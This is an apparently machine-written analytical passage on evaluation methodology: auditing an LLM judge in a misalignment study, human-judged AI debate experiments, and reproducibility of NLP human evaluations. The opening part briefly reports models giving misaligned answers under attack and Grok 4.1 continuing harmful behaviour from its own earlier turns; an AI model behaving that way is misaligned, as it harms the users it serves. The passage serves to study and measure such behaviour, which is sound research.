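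More importantly, the judge caught only 14 of the 34 responses that the rater marked as misaligned, compared with 40 of 47 in the first audit. The researchers deliberately included some borderline cases in the second audit, which makes its detection rate look worse than it would in a random sample. Still, the judge's accuracy in one experiment was a poor guide to its accuracy in the next.

All 20 extra positives depend on one rater's judgment, so a reader can't tell how many are real misses and how many come from a strict standard. The same rater found nothing misaligned in the 35 responses from neutral or protected conditions, but if those responses were obviously harmless, even a strict rater would have passed them.

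If the judge mostly misses bad answers in the conditions where they occur, the true effects are larger than the published ones, so the direction of most results is reliable. Comparisons between two active conditions are less reliable, because the judge might miss more bad answers in one than in the other.

The paper states that human audits confirm every main contrast, and they do confirm some. The rater found 14 of 16 responses misaligned under attack without the protective system prompt and 0 of 12 with it. No plausible difference in strictness would explain that gap.

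There is much less human evidence for the claim that Grok 4.1 continues harmful behaviour from its own earlier turns but resists it when it comes from a tool. The rater found 2 misaligned responses out of 6 in the first case and 0 out of 5 in the second. An exact test gives p = 0.45, and 0 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. The claim may well be right, since the judge found a large gap in the full data (35% against less than 2% with financial advice), but the 11 audited responses add almost no support for it.

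### People who judge a debate

In debate experiments, people are part of the method being tested. Some AI systems may come to know more than the people who supervise them, so researchers want to know whether a non-expert can reach the truth by listening to two experts argue. Reading comprehension is a convenient way to simulate this gap in knowledge. The experts can see a long story and quote from it, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and the arguments.

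*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, using human experts in both. In a debate, one expert argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong one. In a consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter, so reading more does not explain the judges' higher accuracy.

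In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human experts with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without an expert's help. Language models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time, respectively.

The gains of 10 and 28 points measure different things. A judge with no help knows almost nothing about the story, so part of the 28-point gain comes from the information in the arguments and quotations, which one honest expert could also have supplied. The 10-point gain over consultancy isolates the effect of having an opponent. This comparison is more informative, but its smaller gap is harder to establish. Detecting a rise from 74% to 84% with 80% power takes about 260 independent decisions in each condition, while a rise from 60% to 88% takes about 35.

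These counts apply if every decision comes from a different person. When the same people judge repeatedly, the comparison is less precise if some benefit from debate more than others.

Suppose the researchers collect 260 decisions per condition and the benefit varies between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points. Sampling error from the decisions alone gives a standard error of about 3.6 points. Including the variation between judges would raise it to 4.2 with twenty judges or 5.7 with five. A 10-point gain would therefore be significant with twenty judges but not with five.

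The analysis also needs to account for differences between stories and between debaters. Several questions may concern one story, and an unusually confusing story makes all of them harder. When the experts are human, a few skilled debaters may take part in many debates, so the result could depend on who they were. A mixed-effects model can include terms for the judge, the story and the debaters if the data identify all three for every decision.

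Judges must not know which answer is correct, and the design ensures this as long as none of them has read the story. But they can see whether one expert or two are arguing, so they can't be blind to the condition. They may be more suspicious of a lone consultant or pay closer attention to a debate. These reactions are part of how debate works in practice, so they are a problem only for someone who wants to attribute any difference between conditions to the arguments alone.

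A judge also cannot decide the same question in both conditions, because the first set of arguments would influence the second decision. The counterbalanced design described by Judd and colleagues avoids this problem.

Debate experiments have a clear advantage over ratings of features because each question has a known answer. A weakness that all the judges share, such as trusting whoever sounds more confident, therefore shows up as lower accuracy. Interpretability ratings have no known answer to check against, so if five raters all see patterns that aren't there, the ratings go up.

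## Repeated studies: what happens when an evaluation is run again

Researchers can check whether other people would reach the same verdict as a small panel by running the evaluation again with new raters. NLP researchers call this a reproduction. Much of the evidence comes from ReproHum, a UK-funded project with partner laboratories in several countries, and from ReproNLP, a yearly event where those laboratories and other teams reported their results. In ReproHum's experiments, new raters judge the same outputs as the original raters, so these reproductions test the raters and the procedure but not the choice of prompts.

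### Finding studies that could be repeated

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe the project's search for suitable studies. They found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 in the ACL conference and its associated journal that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They dropped 61, including those that needed specialists such as doctors or would have required paying raters more than about $2,000 in total. Of the remaining 116, fewer than 5% gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

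The team then wrote to the authors for all 116 papers. It received replies about 45 papers and enough material to continue with 20. After more questions, it had full details for experiments from 15 papers, or 13%. Authors who replied but could not help had most often left a student post without keeping their files. Some could not say how many raters had taken part or which outputs they had judged. The 13% measures how often outsiders could recover full details, not how many studies were sound, since some authors who never replied may have kept perfect records.

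The team chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. One paper had printed wrong figures, which made some systems look better or worse than they were. Another study had mistakenly kept the items in a fixed order instead of randomising them. Others had combined ratings by choosing a preferred rater instead of averaging, or had dismissed raters for failing an improvised attention check but kept their earlier work. *ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Thomson and colleagues that also lists unclear instructions, improper removal of outliers and overlooked software bugs. A p-value or confidence interval calculated from the affected ratings would not reveal any of these problems.

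The 15 papers are also a favourable sample, because their authors kept records and answered questions. Published reproductions of papers like these may therefore make the whole literature look better than it is.

### From exact copies to agreed solutions

The project had planned to copy each experiment exactly and then change one condition at a time. The flaws in the experiments made this unworkable, because copying a faulty experiment serves little purpose and correcting it makes it a different experiment. The team instead decided to standardise and correct each study before two laboratories ran it independently.

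By the next round, the organisers had given up exact copying. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, call exact copying infeasible and argue that an evaluation should be robust to minor differences. Where the original record was unclear, the laboratories drafted a solution, and both used it once the organisers had approved it. The laboratories did not discuss their results with each other or contact the original authors.

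Rerunning an evaluation with a rebuilt rating form is a fair test of a claim about people in general, because a preference that disappears when the form changes is of little use. But a failed reproduction is then harder to explain, since the raters and the procedure may both have changed.

Better records would reduce the guesswork. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) introduced a standard form, HEDS, for describing a single human evaluation. Later versions have fields for the number, type, expertise and training of the raters, whether they included authors, the exact question they answered and the possible responses. A complete form can still be ambiguous. Belz and colleagues found that authors often believed they had given every detail when their descriptions allowed several readings. They suggest having an outsider fill in the form from the paper, which would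 show where the paper's description is insufficient.

### Measuring how close two results are

Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out the project's measures. CV* measures how far one system's score varies between studies. It is a version of the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, with two corrections for small samples:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/4n) × s* / |m|

Here n is the number of studies, m is the mean of their scores, and s* is the usual standard deviation divided by a constant that corrects its tendency to be too small. The constant is 0.798 for two studies and 0.886 for three. If a scale doesn't start at zero, the researcher first shifts the scores so that the lowest possible score is zero.

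Suppose a system scored 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the original study and 3.85 in the reproduction. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28. The standard deviation is 0.61, or 0.76 after the correction, and CV* is 100 × 1.125 × 0.76/3.28, or about 26. With two studies, CV* is almost exactly the gap between the scores as a percentage of their mean after subtracting 1.

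Belz and Thomson call values up to about 10 good, 10 to about 30 medium, and higher values poor. These bands reflect what earlier reproductions of human evaluations achieved, not how much precision a particular decision needs.

CV* also depends on which end of the scale counts as zero. If one study finds errors in 10% of answers and another finds them in 20%, CV* is 66, which is poor. The same results written as 90% and 80% correct give a CV* of 12, which is medium and close to good. This matters for safety studies, which often report low rates of bad behaviour. If one study finds no errors, CV* is about 199 whether the other finds one error or a thousand.

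Two other measures compare systems with one another. Correlations show whether systems that score high in one study also score high in the other. The share of rankings upheld, which Belz calls P, is the proportion of system pairs that are in the same order in both studies.

### The 2025 round, study by study

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results. It covers eight reproductions of six original experiments, each limited to one quality on one dataset.

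| What raters judged | Raters in each study | Mean CV* | Correlation (r) | Rankings upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of cross-lingual summaries | 7 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | Original unknown, then 120 and 120 | 4.8 and 5.1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 6 of 6 and 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 25.9 | 0.99 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether restyled sentences kept the meaning | 6 | 29.9 | 0.32 | 6 of 15 |
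| Overall quality of long-document summaries | 2 or 4 | 43.5 and 23.3 | 1 and −1 | 1 of 1 and 0 of 1 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.7 | −0.33 | 1 of 3 |

(For the long-document summaries, the overview gives two raters in one table and four in another.)

In the cross-lingual study, systems wrote summaries in a different language from the source text. Raters marked the best and worst of four summaries, and each system's score was the share of times it was marked best minus the share of times it was marked worst. No score changed by more than 0.02 in the repeat, on a scale from −1 to 1. The scoring format accounts for part of the low CV*. If the new raters had found all four systems equally good, the mean CV* would still have been about 16, because all the scores lie near the middle of the scale. The six upheld rankings are stronger evidence, since a random ordering of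 four systems has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the original.

The paraphrase study also used relative judgements, and both reproductions matched its original order. In 2024, two reproductions of a similar experiment by the same researchers, with 180 raters each, also matched its original order.

In the restyling study, systems rewrote 50 sentences to sound more positive, and raters scored from 0 to 100 how well the meaning survived. The original's best system, which had only been told to paraphrase, fell from 90 points to 46 and came last. The other failures are less striking than "6 of 15" suggests, because they were all rankings among four sets of outputs that had scored between 85.3 and 86.8 in the original, two of them tied. Those rankings account for four of the nine failures, and the paraphrasing system accounts for the other five. All four sets still beat the system that had trailed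 them by more than 15 points in the original.

However, the reproduction did not support the paper's main claim that its method was rated about as highly as human rewriting. The two originally differed by about 1 point, but in the reproduction the human texts led by about 10.

Onderková and colleagues, who ran this reproduction, used six crowdworkers in place of six professional raters. They also had to omit a session in which the original raters had practised on ten examples and asked questions. Raters may well need such practice to judge whether a sentence has kept its meaning when its sentiment was supposed to change. Krippendorff's alpha among the new raters was only 0.10, but the original paper reported no agreement figure for comparison. Onderková and colleagues also suggest that people now expect more of AI than they did in 2021. Higher expectations could explain why every score fell,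 but not why the best system became the worst.

Two systems produced the summaries of long documents, so there was only one ranking to check. Raters in the original study and one reproduction preferred MemSum, while raters in the other reproduction narrowly preferred the other system. The reproduction that agreed with the original on the winner nevertheless had the worse CV*. The average ranks imply that its raters declared about 40% of the pairs tied, compared with about 5% in the other two studies, and ties move both systems' average ranks towards first place.

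For the scientific definitions, two raters checked each system's output for factual errors. The original pair agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions contained an error. The new pair's figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large difference between systems almost disappeared. When a definition counted as wrong if either rater objected, the new pair's error rate was 78% for all three systems.

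### Why scores shift while rankings hold

A stricter panel of raters lowers every system's score but doesn't change the differences between systems. Rankings change only if the new raters prefer a different system, or if the original gap was small enough for chance to reverse it.

The study of questions about children's stories shows the distinction well, because another team had already repeated it in 2024.

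| | Original | 2024 reproduction | 2025 reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| Baseline system | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |
| Human-written questions | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| New system's lead over the baseline | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Mean CV* compared with the original | – | 4.8 | 25.9 |

The 2024 raters gave scores close to the original ones, but the new system's lead shrank by nearly half. The 2025 raters were much stricter, but their scores reproduced the lead almost exactly. CV* is far better for the 2024 study, while the correlations and rankings are equally good for both. None of these measures directly compares the size of the lead, which readers need to know if the paper claims a substantial improvement. Researchers could report the lead from each study with a confidence interval alongside the project's measures.

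In a more extreme case from the 2024 round, raters counted repetitions in generated text. Two of the original authors had found 79 and 41 repetitions for two systems and at most one for each of the other four. The new raters found 156 and 84 for the same two systems, and between 9 and 13 for each of the others. Mean CV* was 150, but the correlation between the studies was 0.99, and the same two systems were clearly the most repetitive in both. The studies agreed on how to rank 11 of the 15 pairs of systems, and three of the other four pairs were tied at zero in the original.

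Belz and Thomson regard rankings as the most important result in many contexts. That is right for claims that one system is better than another, but claims about a rate depend on the scores themselves. For example, a developer who will release a model only if raters find errors in fewer than 20% of its answers would approve the first scientific-definition system based on the original pair's ratings but reject it based on the new pair's.

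### How often a sound study would fail by chance

Five of the six experiments in the 2025 round had between two and seven raters, so some disagreement is likely even if every team did its work perfectly. Suppose B's true lead over A is 0.2 points and each panel's estimate has a standard error of 0.21, as in the plain study with raters as the unit of analysis. Each panel would put B ahead 83% of the time, and two panels would disagree about the winner 28% of the time. Published differences also tend to be exaggerated, which makes a failed reproduction even more likely.

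New raters can also uphold the original rankings by chance. If they ordered the systems at random, they would uphold every pairwise ranking half the time with two systems, a sixth of the time with three, and once in 720 times with six. On average they would uphold 50% of the pairwise rankings, whatever the number of systems, so the 6 of 15 upheld for the restyled sentences is no better than chance.

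A comparison between two studies has to allow for error in both. Onderková and colleagues tested whether their average scores differed from the original ones, but treated the original averages as exact. If both averages have the same standard error, the standard error of the difference between them is 1.4 times as large. Drops of 10 to 45 points might remain significant, but with six raters in each study, the evidence is weaker than their test results suggest.

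Two laboratories can also disagree when they repeat the same study. In a 2024 case, raters ranked three explanations of a fact-checker's verdict by how well they covered the important points. A person wrote one explanation and two systems generated the others. One of the systems was also trained to predict the verdict. The first laboratory reproduced all three of the original rankings, and the second reproduced only one.

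That one ranking was the most important because it put the system with the extra training ahead of the system without it, as the original paper had claimed. In the second laboratory's ratings, the human-written explanation fell from first place to last. A summary of "1 of 3 upheld" omits that the comparison between the two systems held in all three studies.

*ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024), the first laboratory's report, gives each rater's average ranks, so a reader can combine the two panels. On the 40 claims that both panels judged, the three original raters favoured the system with extra training by 0.18, 0.28 and 0.08 ranks. The three new raters, all PhD students, favoured it by 0.35, 0.25 and 0.03. Treating the original raters alone as the sample gives a p-value of 0.09. Treating all six as the sample gives an average lead of 0.20 ranks, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.32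 and a p-value of 0.01. A reproduction can therefore provide more evidence about the systems, as well as a pass-or-fail test of the original result. The combined calculation assumes that both sets of raters come from the same population.

Agreement within these panels was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 for the original raters and 0.35 for the new ones, yet both panels reached the same conclusion about the systems. In the scientific-definition study, the published percentages imply that the original pair of raters agreed with each other on about 80% of definitions and the new pair on about 76%, but the two pairs disagreed about which system made the most errors. Belz and Thomson therefore question whether agreement between raters is the right measure of an experiment's quality.

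### What goes with better reproducibility

Belz and colleagues pooled 26 sets of results from the 2023 to 2025 rounds and looked for properties associated with low CV*. All but one of the studies with seven or more raters had a mean CV* below 23. In the overview's table, seven of the nine sets with a mean CV* below 11 offered raters three response options or fewer. CV* averaged 16 when raters compared outputs and 23 when they scored each output separately. The two highest CV* values came from asking raters to count things.

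These patterns are plausible but hard to separate. The 26 sets come from only 18 papers, and many of the studies with large panels also used simple comparisons. Part of the advantage of comparisons comes from arithmetic, because a strict panel can lower every score on a rating scale but cannot rank every system last. CV* therefore cannot show whether comparisons also give more reliable conclusions about which system is better.

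There are exceptions in both directions. One study with three raters per panel had a CV* between 3 and 10 on all three of its criteria. The paper on scientific definitions also had two raters judge fluency, and all three rankings held in both reproductions of that experiment. In a study of news headlines that Belz uses as an example, new raters upheld two of three rankings for social acceptability but reversed all three for overall quality. Reproducibility is therefore specific to the question and the raters, and reproducing the results for one criterion does not show that the others in the same paper are reproducible.

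ReproHum was designed to test such causes with balanced groups of experiments, but eight of the 26 sets still had only one reproduction when Belz and colleagues published their overview of the 2025 round, which they expected to be the last. In 2026, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, started a narrower effort by inviting teams to recheck published interpretability work. Adding a human evaluation was one of the options.

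Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* that identical experiments can give different results because of the sample of raters or items, or because of poor practice. They recommend systematic reviews that combine comparable studies, but such reviews barely exist in NLP.

### Language models as arbiters

A third reproduction could help resolve a conflict between two others, but it takes money and months of work. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, propose asking a group of LLM judges instead. They accept that such judges are unreliable in general, since their agreement with people varies from task to task for unclear reasons. But they argue that when human studies conflict, the judges can be checked against those studies. If different groups of models agree strongly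 with one another, with the original study and with one reproduction, the other reproduction is probably the outlier.

They tested this on three cases from earlier rounds where two reproductions conflicted, and each time the models' results agreed with the original and the reproduction that supported it. In the clearest case, which involved seven sets of meeting summaries, the original, one reproduction and nine groups of models all correlated with one another at 0.89 or above, while the other reproduction correlated with none of them. *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) goes further and reports that models given the instructions written for people match human evaluations better than human judges do.

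The main objection is that the models do not provide independent evidence. Huidrom and Belz reason that when one study disagrees with all the others, it is more likely to be wrong than they are, but this counts each group of models as a separate piece of evidence. The nine groups in the meeting study were different combinations of the same six models, so any two groups had at least two models in common. Models may also share a bias even when they are unrelated.

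Some of the correlations also rest on very few systems. For the fact-checking explanations, one group of models correlated with the original at 0.95. With only three systems, a correlation that high has a p-value of about 0.20.

The 2025 round applied the method to its own conflicting results, using as many models as there had been human raters per item. For the restyled sentences, the models agreed with the original on 10 of 15 rankings and with the reproduction on 9, which did not resolve the conflict. For the long-document summaries, the models gave MemSum an average rank of 1.33 and the other system 1.35. Belz and colleagues count this as agreement with the original because the models preferred MemSum. But its lead of 0.02 is much closer to the result of the conflicting reproduction, where it trailed by 0.03, than to that of the original, where it led by 0.19.

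For the scientific definitions, the models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three systems' outputs, which ranks the systems in the same order as the original raters did. This is some evidence that the new pair was unusual, and Belz and colleagues stress that an unusual panel was not necessarily careless. However, the human raters could look facts up on the internet, and the published procedure does not mention internet access for the models. A specialist could establish which pair was right by checking the definitions on which the two pairs disagreed.

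No specialist can do that for informativeness or overall quality, which depend on what people think. In those cases, a conflict with the models is a good reason to check the data for mistakes, such as a reversed scale or mislabelled systems. If the data are sound, recruiting more raters is the best way to resolve the conflict.
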